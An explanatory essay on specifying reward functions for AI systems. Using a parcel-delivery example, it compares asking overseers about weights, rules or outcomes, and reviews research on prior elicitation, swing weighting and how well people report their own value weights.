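# Asking Human Overseers About Outcomes Instead of Reward Weights

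## Outcomes, weights and rules as things to ask about

Reward specification is the part of building an AI system in which people say what the system should try to achieve, in a form that a training process can use. Many systems learn by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The reward function is the rule that gives each outcome or behaviour its score. The system's overseers are the people whose answers specify or correct that rule. They may be engineers, customers, or paid annotators who read a chatbot's replies.

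A designer can ask an overseer directly for the ingredients of the reward function, such as how much speed and cost matter and what the system must never do. Alternatively, the designer can show or describe concrete results, ask what the overseer thinks of them, and infer the ingredients from the answers. Statisticians have argued for decades over a similar choice about how to get an expert's knowledge into a model, and many concluded that experts should be asked only about things they could observe. That advice concerns beliefs, and whether it also applies to values is less clear than it may seem.

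### A reward function with three weights

Take a service that delivers parcels in a city, with software that picks the vehicle and the route. Three measurements describe how a trip turned out: minutes taken, euros spent and parcels damaged. A measured property that enters the reward function is a feature. In the simplest common form, the reward function multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds up the results:

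$$R(x) = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$$

Here *x* is the list of features of one trip and *w* is the list of weights. Suppose the weights are −0.2 per minute, −1 per euro and −6 per damaged parcel. A trip that takes 30 minutes, costs 8 euros and damages nothing scores −6 − 8 = −14. A trip that takes 40 minutes, costs 5 euros and also damages nothing scores −8 − 5 = −13, so the software should choose the slower, cheaper trip.

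Minutes, euros and broken parcels are observable outcomes, since anyone can check the clock, the invoice and the box. The weights are latent, so no one can measure a value such as −0.2 directly. They set the exchange rates between outcomes. Five minutes count as much as one euro, and one damaged parcel counts as much as 6 euros or 30 minutes.

Choosing the features also takes work. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start with a loose list of aims for a road trip and repeatedly ask why each one matters. This turns "avoid traffic" into "minimize time", which they measure as trip duration in seconds. For aims they can't measure directly, they use proxies, such as peak acceleration for the risk of collisions. They fit the weights only after choosing the features, using people's choices between pairs of trips.

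The linear form assumes that enough of one good thing always makes up for a lack of another. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which explains to officials how to choose between options when objectives conflict, therefore calls such models compensatory. The linear form also requires the trade-off between two features to stay the same whatever the level of a third. An overseer might well reject that for parcels, because saving ten minutes is worth two euros if the vase arrives whole and nothing if it arrives in pieces. The guide advises listening for the words "it depends", a sign that the features need rethinking before anyone argues about weights.

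### From preferences to rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of training a system on people's answers about outcomes. Developers show people two outputs, for instance two replies to the same question, and each person picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives every output a score, and a further stage of training pushes the system towards outputs with high scores. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference in reward:

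$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the picks that people actually made become as probable as possible under this formula.

The rewards of the two delivery trips above differ by one point, and the formula gives a 73% chance that an overseer picks the slower, cheaper one. Equal rewards give 50%, and a five-point gap gives over 99%. Doubling all three weights widens the one-point gap to two points and raises the 73% to 88%, but it doesn't change which trip is better. The overall size of the weights therefore only describes how consistently people choose. Shi and Knox, whose method treats every answer as correct, drop the overall size and keep only the weights' proportions to one another.

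Unlike the weights in the delivery example, the parameters of a chatbot's reward model have no names. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a review of methods for questioning experts, uses neural networks as its extreme case of a model whose parameters no expert could be expected to interpret. Such a network has no entry for politeness that someone could fill in. Developers who want to ask directly about a chatbot's values therefore cannot ask for the model's own weights, and in practice they ask for principles or grading criteria.

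### Five kinds of question

Most of what designers put to overseers falls under one of five headings.

| Kind of question | As put to an overseer of the delivery service | What the answer expresses |
|---|---|---|
| State a weight | "How many points should a trip lose for each minute it takes?" | A value, as a number in a model |
| State a rule | "What must the software never do to save time?" | A value, as a condition on behaviour |
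| Predict what will happen | "If this parcel goes by bicycle at five o'clock, how long will it take?" | A belief |
| Judge an outcome | "This trip took 40 minutes, cost 5 euros and broke nothing. How good was it, out of ten?" | A value, applied to one case |
| Compare two outcomes | "Would you rather have that trip, or one of 30 minutes for 8 euros?" | A value, applied to a difference |

A rule can forbid a trade outright. Under the delivery weights, the software would accept a damaged parcel in exchange for 31 minutes saved. An overseer who says "never damage a parcel to save time" rules that out for any number of minutes, and no finite weight on damage can do the same if the time saved can grow without limit. Rules can also include conditions, such as "unless the customer has agreed", that a short list of features may leave out. AI developers use "constitution" to mean a written statement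 of principles that they use to train or grade a system, so a constitution consists largely of rules. A rubric, a list of criteria for grading a system's output, is closer to a set of weights, and an author who assigns points to each criterion has stated weights.

People often mix predictions with value judgments, which can make their answers misleading. Suppose two overseers, Anna and Ben, both hold the weights above, and a designer asks each whether a parcel should go by van or by cargo bike. Both expect the van to take 30 minutes, cost 5.30 euros and break nothing, for a score of −11.3. Both expect the bike to take 25 minutes and cost 6 euros, for a score of −11 before any breakage. They disagree only about how often bikes break parcels. Anna thinks they break one in ten, so the bike's expected score is −11.6 and she picks the van. Ben thinks they break one in a hundred, gets −11.06, and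 picks the bike. They agree on every weight, and a week of breakage records could settle their dispute. But a designer who reads their answers as pure statements of value will wrongly conclude that Anna cares more about damage, or less about time, than Ben does.

Decision analysts know this problem well. *An Introductory Guide* has subject matter experts advise on how each option will perform, leaving out their own preferences, while a separate group of "decision stakeholders" says how much the performance matters. One person may do both jobs, but at different times. The Government Analysis Function also warns that when people directly rate options on a criterion with no defined scale, their ratings mix how well an option performs with how much they want that performance. *Multi-criteria analysis*, an older UK government manual, uses decision theory to explain that someone may prefer A to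 B, even though the two are equally valuable, only because A is more likely to happen.

The wording of a comparison affects how much the overseer has to predict. The answer to "Van or bike?" depends on both the overseer's beliefs and their values. The overseer has much less to predict when asked, "A trip of 30 minutes for 5.30 euros, or one of 25 minutes for 6 euros, both with the parcel intact?" Some prediction always remains (an overseer may imagine a customer annoyed by the extra five minutes' wait), but the overseer no longer has to estimate the breakage rate, which the designer can get from records instead.

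### Why "how important is time?" has no answer yet

Suppose a manager looks at the three weights and wants to know how important time is. Without their minus signs, the weights add up to 0.2 + 1 + 6 = 7.2. Time's share is 0.2 out of 7.2, or about 3%, so time looks unimportant.

Now suppose a colleague records trips in hours. A penalty of 0.2 per minute is a penalty of 12 per hour, so the weight on time becomes −12, the sum becomes 19, and time's share rises to 63%. The 30-minute trip still loses 6 points for its duration, every trip keeps its old score, and the software makes the same choices. If trips were recorded in seconds, as Shi and Knox record them, time's share would drop to about 0.05%.

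An overseer who answers "time is very important, say 60%" has not yet given the designer anything that could go into the reward function, because the right weight depends on the units. Exchange rates between outcomes don't have this problem. If preventing damage to one parcel is worth half an hour, that is true whether time is measured in minutes or hours, so an overseer can answer the question "how much longer may a trip take if that saves one parcel from damage?"

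Fixing the units isn't enough, because people who talk about importance usually have a range of possibilities in mind. Suppose trips in one city take between 20 and 50 minutes, cost between 4 and 9 euros, and damage either one parcel or none. Going from the worst outcome to the best is worth 30 × 0.2 = 6 points for time, 5 for cost, and 6 for damage, so time makes up 6 of 17 points, or about 35%. In a second city, costs and damage vary as much as in the first, but every trip takes between 28 and 33 minutes. Time there makes up only 1 of 12 points, or about 8%, even though the overseer minds a lost minute just as much as in the first city.

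The manual gives the example of a car buyer who thinks price matters greatly. If the five cars on the shortlist differ by only £200, price deserves a low weight in that decision, but it may deserve more if they differ by £2,000. The manual compares the scales for different criteria to Celsius and Fahrenheit, since a degree Celsius is a bigger step than a degree Fahrenheit. It also describes an invented family choosing a toaster. Fred, the father, insists that even toasting matters most, until his elder daughter points out that every toaster on their list toasts evenly. The family gives evenness 15 points out of 100 and price 30, though Fred remains unhappy about it.

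Analysts deal with this by swing weighting, in which they ask people to compare the full change from worst to best on one criterion with the full change on another. The Government Analysis Function says that assigning weights based on a criterion's name and perceived importance is "not a valid approach". Its guide gives the example of safety, which gets a huge weight because of its name even where the options hardly differ in safety. Nobody can answer "How important is time?" until someone has fixed the units and the ranges. Swing weighting fixes them, which turns a question about weights into something close to a comparison of outcomes.

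### Where the advice about observables comes from

Statisticians came to the problem through prior elicitation, which turns an expert's knowledge into a probability distribution over a model's parameters before anyone has seen the data. Suppose a statistician models delivery time as a fixed number of minutes plus some number of minutes per kilometre. The statistician can ask a dispatcher for the minutes per kilometre, which is a parameter, or ask how long trips of 2 km and 5 km will take. If the dispatcher says 20 and 32 minutes, the extra 3 km take 12 minutes, so the parameter is 4 minutes per kilometre. (In a full method, the statistician would also ask how sure the dispatcher is.) Kadane and Wolfson (1998), in *Experiences in Elicitation*, discuss both approaches, calling questions about the parameters themselves "structural elicitation" and questions about what people would observe under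 stated conditions "predictive elicitation".

In a 1980 paper that Mikkola and colleagues quote, Joseph Kadane and colleagues left open whether parameters exist but raised a practical objection to asking about them, which was that "even experienced observers have trouble answering questions on their beliefs about them". *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues, 2020) explains that experts can answer questions about data because they know which values are plausible in their own field, even if they have never understood the model. The financial modeller Nick Firoozye makes the same case more bluntly in *Prior distributions on derived quantities rather than on parameters themselves*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, where he argues that people have no priors on parameters, only on how a model behaves. Gelman replied that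 either kind of prior can make sense, depending on the setting.

*Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models* (2023) says the consensus of the literature is to ask experts about observable quantities rather than parameters, a somewhat stronger claim than the works it cites make. By Mikkola and colleagues' account, Kadane and Wolfson reported some agreement that experts should assess only observable quantities, but concluded that the choice depends on whether the parameters mean something to the expert. They thought economists were "quite used to thinking parametrically". Mikkola and colleagues want methods that accept both kinds of answer, and they note that most research still asks about parameters. *elicito* (2025), a software package for this work, rests on a similar view that answers about parameters can be highly informative, but experts often cannot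 interpret the questions. A dispatcher who puts a price on delay every working day may, like the economists, be used to thinking in parameters.

The parallel with reward functions is close but incomplete. Weights correspond to the parameters and outcomes to the data. The dispatcher who predicts 32 minutes will find out this afternoon whether that was right, but an overseer who gives a trip seven out of ten will never see a true score to compare it with, because people can observe an outcome but not its value.

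### Accuracy and coherence

Research on human judgement uses two standards, and the gap just described affects only one of them. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, takes them from the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. Correspondence, or accuracy, is agreement with events in the world, and coherence is agreement with the rules of logic or some other formal model. *How generalizable is good judgment*, a study of forecasters, uses the same two standards.

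A belief is accurate if it agrees with what happens. If a dispatcher gives each trip a 90% chance of arriving on time, about 90% of the trips should be on time. No event can check a value in this way, so designers have to use a weaker standard. They can test whether the weights agree with held-out choices, which the same person made but the designer didn't use to work out the weights, or with the judgements people make once they know the consequences. Both tests rely on more human answers, which can be careless or change from one week to the next.

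A person's answers are coherent if they can all be true of one model at once. A dispatcher who gives an 80% chance of arrival within 30 minutes and a 70% chance of arrival within 40 is incoherent, since every trip that arrives within 30 minutes also arrives within 40. An overseer's answers are incoherent if they say that ten minutes are worth 2 euros, that a damaged parcel is worth 6 euros, and that a damaged parcel is worth 20 minutes. The first two answers imply that a damaged parcel is worth 30 minutes, so no single set of weights fits all three. A designer can find this inconsistency without running any deliveries, but an overseer who misremembers every price by the same factor will still pass the check.

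## What prior elicitation found about accuracy and coherence

Statisticians who advise asking only about observables usually expect experts to describe what they know more accurately when asked about things they have seen, and to give answers that fit together better when turned into a model. Researchers have rarely tested the claim about accuracy, and the direct comparisons mostly recorded how people felt about their answers or how far the resulting priors differed. The claim about coherence is largely mathematical and holds only when the analyst arranges the questions in the right way.

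### The case for predictive elicitation

Most models in this literature are regressions, which predict an outcome by multiplying each predictor by a number, its coefficient, and adding up the results, much as the delivery company's reward function does with its weights. Unlike a predictive question, a structural question about a coefficient requires the expert to know what the model holds fixed while the corresponding predictor changes.

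A regression prior has to specify how the coefficients vary together, as well as which values of each are likely. According to Mikkola and colleagues, Kadane and Wolfson observed that experts don't usually think about correlations between coefficients, and argued that asking about outcomes captures them indirectly.

The dispatcher from the earlier example shows how. Besides the 4 minutes per kilometre, their averages of 20 minutes for 2 km and 32 minutes for 5 km imply a fixed 12 minutes per trip. Suppose they add that each average could be off by about 2 minutes (a standard deviation of 2), and that an error in one says nothing about the other. Writing $T_2$ and $T_5$ for the two averages, the fixed time *a* and the minutes per kilometre *b* are

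$$a = \frac{5T_2 - 2T_5}{3}, \qquad b = \frac{T_5 - T_2}{3}$$

The fixed time then has a standard deviation of 3.6 minutes, the minutes per kilometre have a standard deviation of 0.94, and the correlation between the two is −0.92. The correlation is negative because if the fixed time is longer than the dispatcher thinks, each kilometre has to take less time for the predictions to be correct. The dispatcher never mentioned a correlation and probably couldn't have estimated one.

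Now suppose the analyst asks about *a* and *b* separately, and the dispatcher gives exactly the right average and spread for each. The analyst hears nothing about a correlation, so he or she treats the two as independent. The resulting model gives the average 5 km trip a standard deviation of 5.9 minutes, where the dispatcher would have said 2. The prior therefore overstates the dispatcher's uncertainty by a factor of about three, even though both answers were correct.

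The calculation assumed that the errors in the two predictions are independent. The same assumption underlies the conditional means prior, a method that Edward Bedrick and colleagues published in 1996 and that Mikkola and colleagues consider perhaps the best known of its kind. This assumption can easily be false, since a dispatcher who has underestimated the traffic will be wrong in the same direction about short and long trips. Someone still has to consider how the errors are related, but they can do this for predictions about trips instead of for coefficients.

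Low Choy, O'Leary and Mengersen (2009), in *Elicitation by design in ecology*, add that predictive questions may reduce bias from experts' own interests, because the experts can't easily see how an answer will move the prior. One of their cases concerns the benchmark that a patch of vegetation must reach to count as in good natural condition. If ecologists are asked to name the benchmark directly, a cautious one will name a high value to avoid passing degraded sites, and another will name a low value to avoid missing good ones. Their answers then depend on how much they mind each kind of mistake as well as on what they know about vegetation.

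Low Choy and her co-authors therefore split the question. Experts imagine 100 sites in good condition and say what values they would expect, such as the number of large trees, then do the same for degraded sites. An analyst can use these answers to calculate how many sites of each kind a given benchmark would misclassify, and environmental managers can decide which mistakes they would rather make.

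### When experts can answer about parameters

A parameter can mean something to an expert even if nobody can observe it directly, as Kadane and Wolfson thought was true for economists. Mikkola and colleagues give the example of a star's weight. Nobody can measure it directly, but it means something outside the statistical model that estimates it, and an astronomer can sensibly be uncertain about it. Many parameters in social science have no meaning outside their model.

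Low Choy and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think direct questions suit experts who have already analysed their knowledge in the model's terms, while indirect questions suit people whose knowledge comes from fieldwork. They describe a 1996 study of logging and wildlife in which Francis Crome and colleagues interviewed 15 experts. The interviewers asked each expert to estimate the percentage change in species counts due to logging, choosing a figure that the true effect was equally likely to be above or below. That effect is a parameter of the model, but an ecologist who reads before-and-after surveys has seen many percentages like it. The answers differed so much that Crome's team ran separate analyses using the views of a conservationist, a lay person and someone from the logging industry.

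Experts may even be able to report correlations directly. In two experiments published in 2000, Robert Clemen and colleagues compared six ways of asking how strongly two quantities are related. According to Mikkola and colleagues, the main result was that asking for the correlation outright is a reasonable approach. Other researchers have found that correlations are hard to assess, and a correlation between two regression coefficients is probably harder to judge than one between height and weight. Still, the result counts against the idea that knowledge of correlations can only be elicited indirectly.

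Predictive questions have their own difficulties. If the dispatcher says that a 2 km trip takes between 15 and 25 minutes, they may be unsure of the average, or they may know the average well and be describing how much trips vary. The model needs to distinguish between the two. In 1988 Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler proposed asking about the average alone and covering the variation in separate questions. But experiments going back to the 1960s found that when data are lopsided, people's estimates of the mean were too close to the median. Delivery times are lopsided, since a half-hour trip can arrive an hour late but not an hour early. People may therefore misjudge the average delivery time, even though anyone with the company's records could calculate it.

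Large models also make elicitation difficult. A method that Kadane and colleagues published in 1980 works with at least four predictors, but Mikkola and colleagues rule out using it for hundreds because the number of questions grows too fast. In complex models, quite different parameters can predict nearly the same outcomes, so even perfect answers may not identify which parameters the expert's knowledge supports.

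### PriorWeaver and its 17 newcomers

*PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison of the two kinds of question. The researchers recruited 17 people, mostly students, who knew ordinary regression but had never done a Bayesian analysis, the kind that combines a prior with data. Each participant described how college students' exam scores depend on study hours and attendance, and how gym members' weight depends on height and exercise. They used the PriorWeaver tool for one task and a parameter-setting interface for the other. The researchers varied the order and which interface was paired with which task.

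In PriorWeaver, the user builds a small invented dataset by adding points to charts and linking them, for example to make a student who studies a lot, attends every class and scores 90. The software draws 100 random samples of 50 rows from this dataset, fits the regression to each sample, and uses the spread of the fitted coefficients to set the priors. In the other interface, the user draws a histogram for each coefficient directly. Both interfaces then display the exam scores or weights that the priors predict, so the people setting parameters also saw outcomes before they finished.

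Fifteen of the 17 participants struggled to express what they knew as parameters. Ten of the 17 mostly guessed, then adjusted their guesses until the predictions looked right. The other seven did predictive elicitation without the software's help, by thinking about outcomes first and translating them into parameters. One reasoned that a student with the maximum study hours and full attendance should score 100, and worked out from this that both coefficients should be about 0.5.

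The participants rated PriorWeaver higher for comfort (Z = −2.87 in a test on the paired ratings), clarity (−2.68), ease of expression (3.02), and how well the final priors matched their own knowledge (−2.40). Dividing the size of each Z by the square root of 17 gives rough effect sizes between 0.58 and 0.73, which are large by the usual convention but very imprecise with so few people. For one other rating, the paper reports a p-value under 0.01, but its Z of −2.28 corresponds to about 0.02. People spent about as long on either interface, although they went through more rounds of adjustment when setting parameters. Four found PriorWeaver more tedious and harder to learn at first, and four had trouble saying how the variables were related.

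None of these measures shows whether the priors were accurate. The ratings record whether people thought the priors matched their knowledge. Xiao and colleagues also judged the predictions made with PriorWeaver to be more reasonable, because most predicted exam scores fell between 20 and 100 points and most predicted weights between 40 and 150 kg. Both tasks came from public datasets about students and gym members, so the researchers could have scored each prior against real exam results and weights, but they report no such comparison. They also say that PriorWeaver doesn't assess whether the beliefs people enter are valid. If a participant is wrong about how much attendance matters, the prior will contain that mistake even if the tool works perfectly.

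Some of PriorWeaver's benefit may come from its linked charts rather than from the kind of question it asks. The charts show all the variables together, while the alternative interface shows coefficients one by one. The participants were also newcomers, so the study doesn't show how economists or experienced modellers would have done.

The study also does not test the argument about correlations. PriorWeaver fits a separate distribution to each coefficient, and Xiao and colleagues leave joint priors to future work. The invented students contain information about how the coefficients vary together, but the software discards it at the last step. In the delivery example, discarding this kind of information increased the uncertainty from 2 minutes to 5.9.

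### Two experts and a rock-wallaby

Ecologists have compared the methods on a harder problem, predicting where the threatened Australian brush-tailed rock-wallaby lives. *Comparison of three expert elicitation methods for logistic regression* (O'Leary, Choy and colleagues, 2009) tried three methods on two experts. Two of the methods were indirect, one using a computerised map and the other an interactive graphical tool. The third was a questionnaire that asked directly how a habitat variable affects the chance of finding a wallaby. In Low Choy and colleagues' description of the map-based tool, the expert looks at a site and its features and gives a range for the probability that wallabies are present, and the software then fits a regression to the answers for all the sites.

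O'Leary and colleagues compared the resulting priors for two variables, the steepness of the slope and the direction it faces. They found both similarities and differences between methods, and did not conclude that one was best. The study had two experts, so a difference between methods is hard to tell apart from a difference between two people, or between one person's answers on two occasions. O'Leary and colleagues advise choosing a method based on the expert's statistical knowledge and skill with maps, and on time, money and access to experts. Researchers later used a successor to the map-based tool with nine experts, but did not compare it with other methods.

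Al-Awadhi and Garthwaite (2006), in *Quantifying expert opinion for modelling fauna habitat distributions*, came closer to measuring accuracy. They asked a group of Australian ecologists how features of the environment relate to where rare animals live, and combined the answers with field data. They then used cross-validation, fitting a model to part of the data and checking its predictions against the rest, to compare several forms of prior with a standard regression that used no expert knowledge. But the ecologists all answered questions about observables, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better or worse if asked about coefficients.

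O'Leary and colleagues point out that expert knowledge helps most with rare species, because experts know things that the records don't contain. This makes the experts' accuracy difficult to test, because a researcher would have to check it against those same sparse records.

Some experiments have scored people's answers for accuracy, but they varied the form of the question, not whether it asked about parameters or outcomes. Mikkola and colleagues describe one by Ali Abbas and colleagues (2008) with 103 participants. Some questions fixed a probability and asked for a value, as in "what time will half of the trips beat?" Others fixed a value and asked for a probability, as in "what share of trips will take under 30 minutes?" Asking for values had a slight but consistent advantage, including in accuracy. In a 1994 study of 192 people, Jan van Lenthe found that a program showing people how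 their answers would be scored made those answers more accurate and better calibrated. Mathematically equivalent questions can thus draw answers of different quality, so a designer who has decided to ask about outcomes still has to choose which form of question to use.

The oldest comparison that Mikkola and colleagues cite is Robert Winkler's 1967 study of four ways to elicit a prior for a proportion. In one, the analyst asks how an imaginary sample would change the expert's estimate. Suppose the dispatcher thinks 80% of trips arrive on time, and the analyst asks what they would think if only 10 of the next 20 did. If they say 65%, they are giving their past experience the same weight as 20 trips, since 16 on-time trips out of 20 plus 10 out of 20 makes 26 out of 40. Winkler doubted that experts carry a single true prior, and thought an analyst could at most look for one that the expert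 finds satisfactory. On that view, it is reasonable to judge an elicitation method by its agreement with the expert's own expectations, which Xiao and colleagues measured, but that agreement doesn't show whether the expert is right.

### Answers that cannot all be true

Suppose the delivery company wants to know what share of parcels arrive on time, arrive late, or never arrive. Statisticians usually describe uncertainty about one share with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The sum *a* + *b* reflects how sure the expert is. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 14 and 6 has a mean of 70% and represents about as much knowledge as 20 observed trips. For several shares that must add up to one, statisticians typically use the Dirichlet distribution, in which each share taken alone follows a beta distribution.

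It is tempting to ask about each share separately and assemble the answers. Mikkola and colleagues warn that the resulting beta distributions will almost certainly fit no Dirichlet distribution, because their means have to add up to one and *a* + *b* has to be the same for all of them. Here is what the dispatcher might say:

| Share of parcels | *a* | *b* | Mean | *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
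| On time | 14 | 6 | 70% | 20 |
| Late | 10 | 40 | 20% | 50 |
| Never | 3 | 17 | 15% | 20 |

The means add up to 105%, which is impossible under any model. The unequal sums in the last column rule out the Dirichlet distribution, but a more flexible model might fit them. The dispatcher could also state uncertainties that no distribution fits, such as a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for the on-time share and 2 points for each of the other two. This is impossible because the on-time share can only change by as much as the other two together.

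Statisticians have published ways to adjust the separate answers until they fit a Dirichlet distribution. The adjusted answers are coherent but no longer quite what the expert said. Better questions avoid this problem by making the shares add up from the start. The dispatcher can sort 100 imagined parcels into three piles, or say what share arrives on time and then what share of the rest arrives late instead of never. If they answer 70% and two thirds, the shares are 70%, 20% and 10%. Any other pair of percentages would also give shares that add up to 100%.

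Correlations can conflict in a less visible way. Suppose rain, rush hour and hills each add some minutes to a trip, and the dispatcher isn't sure how many. Asked about the three coefficients in pairs, they give a correlation of 0.8 between rain and rush hour, 0.8 between rush hour and hills, and 0.1 between rain and hills. Each number looks plausible. But the two correlations of 0.8 set a lower limit on the third:

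$$\rho_{13} \ge \rho_{12}\,\rho_{23} - \sqrt{(1-\rho_{12}^2)(1-\rho_{23}^2)} = 0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$$

A table of correlations like the dispatcher's is not positive-definite, which means that some combination of the coefficients would have a variance of zero or less. With each coefficient measured in units of its own standard deviation, rain plus hills minus 1.5 times rush hour would have a variance of −0.35. Variance can't be negative, so no prior matches the answers. Ten coefficients have 45 correlations, and someone who gives them one by one can't see which values are consistent with the rest.

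Kadane and colleagues (1980), and later Paul Garthwaite and James Dickey (1988), dealt with this by asking about outcomes in a fixed sequence. Roughly, the dispatcher first says how long one kind of trip takes on average and how unsure they are. The analyst then asks what average they would expect for a second kind of trip, and how unsure they would still be, if the first average turned out to be 25 minutes. The questions about a third kind assume averages for the first two, and so on. Each step adds a row to the table, and the table stays valid as long as the dispatcher is never completely certain.

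Low Choy and colleagues describe another route, from a project that divided land into ecological regions. The model needed the averages of several landscape measurements in each region and a table of how those measurements vary together. Experts would have found these hard to state, but they had already drawn boundaries on a map. Analysts calculated the averages and tables from the sites inside each boundary, which ensures that each table is internally consistent if there are enough sites.

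In all these cases, the arrangement of the questions guarantees coherence. Answers about outcomes can contradict each other too, like those of the dispatcher who gave a higher chance of arriving within 30 minutes than within 40. Questions about parameters can be arranged just as carefully. Mikkola and colleagues give the example of two drugs whose effects an expert believes are related. The analyst can ask how effective one drug is, then how many times as effective the other is. The expert can usually estimate that ratio without considering the first answer.

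A guarantee of coherence also removes a useful check. The conditional means prior uses exactly as many questions about outcomes as there are coefficients, so almost any answers will fit perfectly, including careless ones. In the delivery example, two answers determined both parameters, so it would have taken a third question, about 8 km trips, to test the fit. The earlier answers imply 44 minutes, and if the dispatcher says 60, either one of the answers is wrong or delivery time doesn't rise linearly with distance. Mikkola and colleagues recommend asking more questions than the model needs, because a compromise between slightly inconsistent answers usually represents the expert better than an exact fit to the minimum number of answers.

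### Why there are so few tests

The Mikkola review lists four properties one might want in an elicitation method, taken from a 2010 review of medical research by Sindhu Johnson and colleagues. The method should capture what the expert really believes, give the same result when repeated, respond when beliefs change, and be affordable. Capturing real beliefs may be the hardest to assess, and even real beliefs can fail to match events, which matters to a company that wants parcels to arrive on time. According to Low Choy and colleagues, Kadane and Wolfson argued that analysts shouldn't adjust experts' answers to match actual results, because the aim is to elicit "expert, not perfect, opinions".

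Mikkola and colleagues found very few projects that had compared several elicitation methods empirically, all tied to particular applications. They name three, including Winkler's. Elicitation researchers have no equivalent of the shared datasets that machine learning researchers use to compare algorithms. Part of the reason is that a realistic test needs highly trained experts to do complicated work on unfamiliar software, and building a serious model can take weeks or months.

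The measures researchers use have weaknesses. An expert's opinion of a prior may have the same biases as the prior itself, which is a reason for caution about the ratings in the PriorWeaver study. Speed can also mislead, since people may finish quickly because a task has worn them out. Mikkola and colleagues conclude that the field still needs more research on when to ask about parameters and when to ask about observables.

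They also counted the methods they found in a literature search in March 2021. Only one method for asking about observables, by Hartmann and colleagues, could be used with any model, while 27 were specific to one model or family of models. A comparison made on one kind of regression may therefore not hold for another. An analyst who changes the model halfway through a project may also have to find a new elicitation method. PriorWeaver covers a fairly broad family of regressions, but only with continuous variables.

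Mikkola and colleagues suggest an experiment to get around the lack of a known right answer. Researchers would invent a model, let participants learn from data it generates, and then test which questions recover the model's parameters. Because the participants' beliefs would come from a known source, researchers could score questions about parameters and questions about outcomes against the same truth. A similar experiment on values would have to teach people what to want, so it would not show how well they can report the weights they already have.

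## How well people report their own weights, and how stable their choices are

No event can show whether someone's values are right, so researchers who study how well people report their values have to compare those reports with a substitute for the truth. Their results depend partly on which substitute they choose.

### Substitutes for a true value

The usual substitute is a set of held-out choices. Testing weights against them assumes that choices express values, although people also choose by mistake, from habit, or because they believe something false. The test can also favour one method over another. If people answer the held-out questions by picking between two options, weights fitted to their earlier picks will capture any quirks in how they pick, but weights they stated directly may not.

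Researchers can also ask the same question again. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) repeatedly samples people's views over time on who should receive a donated kidney, so that the results are more likely to reflect deeply held views than fleeting ones. This method assumes people's values stay the same between sessions, and it only catches errors that vary. For example, an overseer who always forgets that customers have to wait at home for parcels will give the same mistaken answer each time.

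A third option is to trust the judgements that people endorse after reflection. In *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, Hauser, Dong and Ding had people reflect on what they wanted from a car or a mobile phone before describing it, then asked them one to three weeks later which models they would consider. They point out that all methods of measuring preferences assume that the preferences last. Relying on reflection also assumes that thinking reveals what someone values, but it might change their mind or just produce a good justification.

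People can justify choices they never made. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes "choice blindness" experiments in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice. On some trials the experimenters secretly show them the face they rejected, and participants explain why it is more attractive. Researchers have found the same effect with political preferences and moral judgements. A designer who asks overseers for reasons can't assume that a fluent reason is what drove the choice, although the same paper cites other experiments in which people had reasonable access to what drove their decisions.

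### Overrating what barely matters

Psychologists have long compared the weights people state with the weights their judgements imply. In a typical study of self-insight, a person rates many cases that differ on a few features. The researcher infers the person's weights by fitting a regression to the ratings, and gets the stated weights by asking the person to divide 100 points among the features. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this research in 1971 and found that people overestimated how much they relied on minor features and underestimated how much they relied on the few that mattered most.

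Suppose a manager rates trips almost entirely by whether the parcel arrived intact, but reports weights of 40 points for damage and 30 each for time and cost. Software that used those weights would accept breakages that the manager would have marked down severely.

People may know more about their weights than they can put into numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, tested whether people could pick out their own inferred weights from a set that included other people's. Many could, even though their stated weights had suggested little insight. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* gave this idea less support. It asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves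 than the ones researchers had inferred from their decisions. Doctors may therefore fail to recognise their inferred weights because any table of weights is hard to recognise.

A mismatch between stated and inferred weights doesn't show which is wrong. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes these studies as comparing two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by statistics and one by asking the person. The statistical attempt can fail too. If long trips are nearly always expensive, a regression can't separate a manager's dislike of the time from dislike of the cost, and a few unusual ratings may shift most of the weight from one to the other.

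### Weights that hardly respond to the range

In the second city described earlier, trips take between 28 and 33 minutes, so time should get about 8% of the total weight instead of the 35% it had in the first city. If an overseer still says 35%, five minutes would be worth 6 points, and the software would pay up to 1.20 euros to save a minute that the overseer values at 20 cents.

Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber tested whether people adjust their weights when an attribute's range changes in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). People adjusted less than the theory requires with both methods tested, though the error was smaller when a regression produced the weights than when people stated the ratios between them. Their range sensitivity index is 0 if people don't adjust at all and 1 if they adjust fully. *The benefits of global scaling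 in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collected the published values of this index. Von Nitzsch and Weber's ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

How the question is asked makes a large difference. Gregory Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they stated trade-offs. Fischer proposed that people consider ranges to the extent that the task makes them compare a change in one feature with a change in another.

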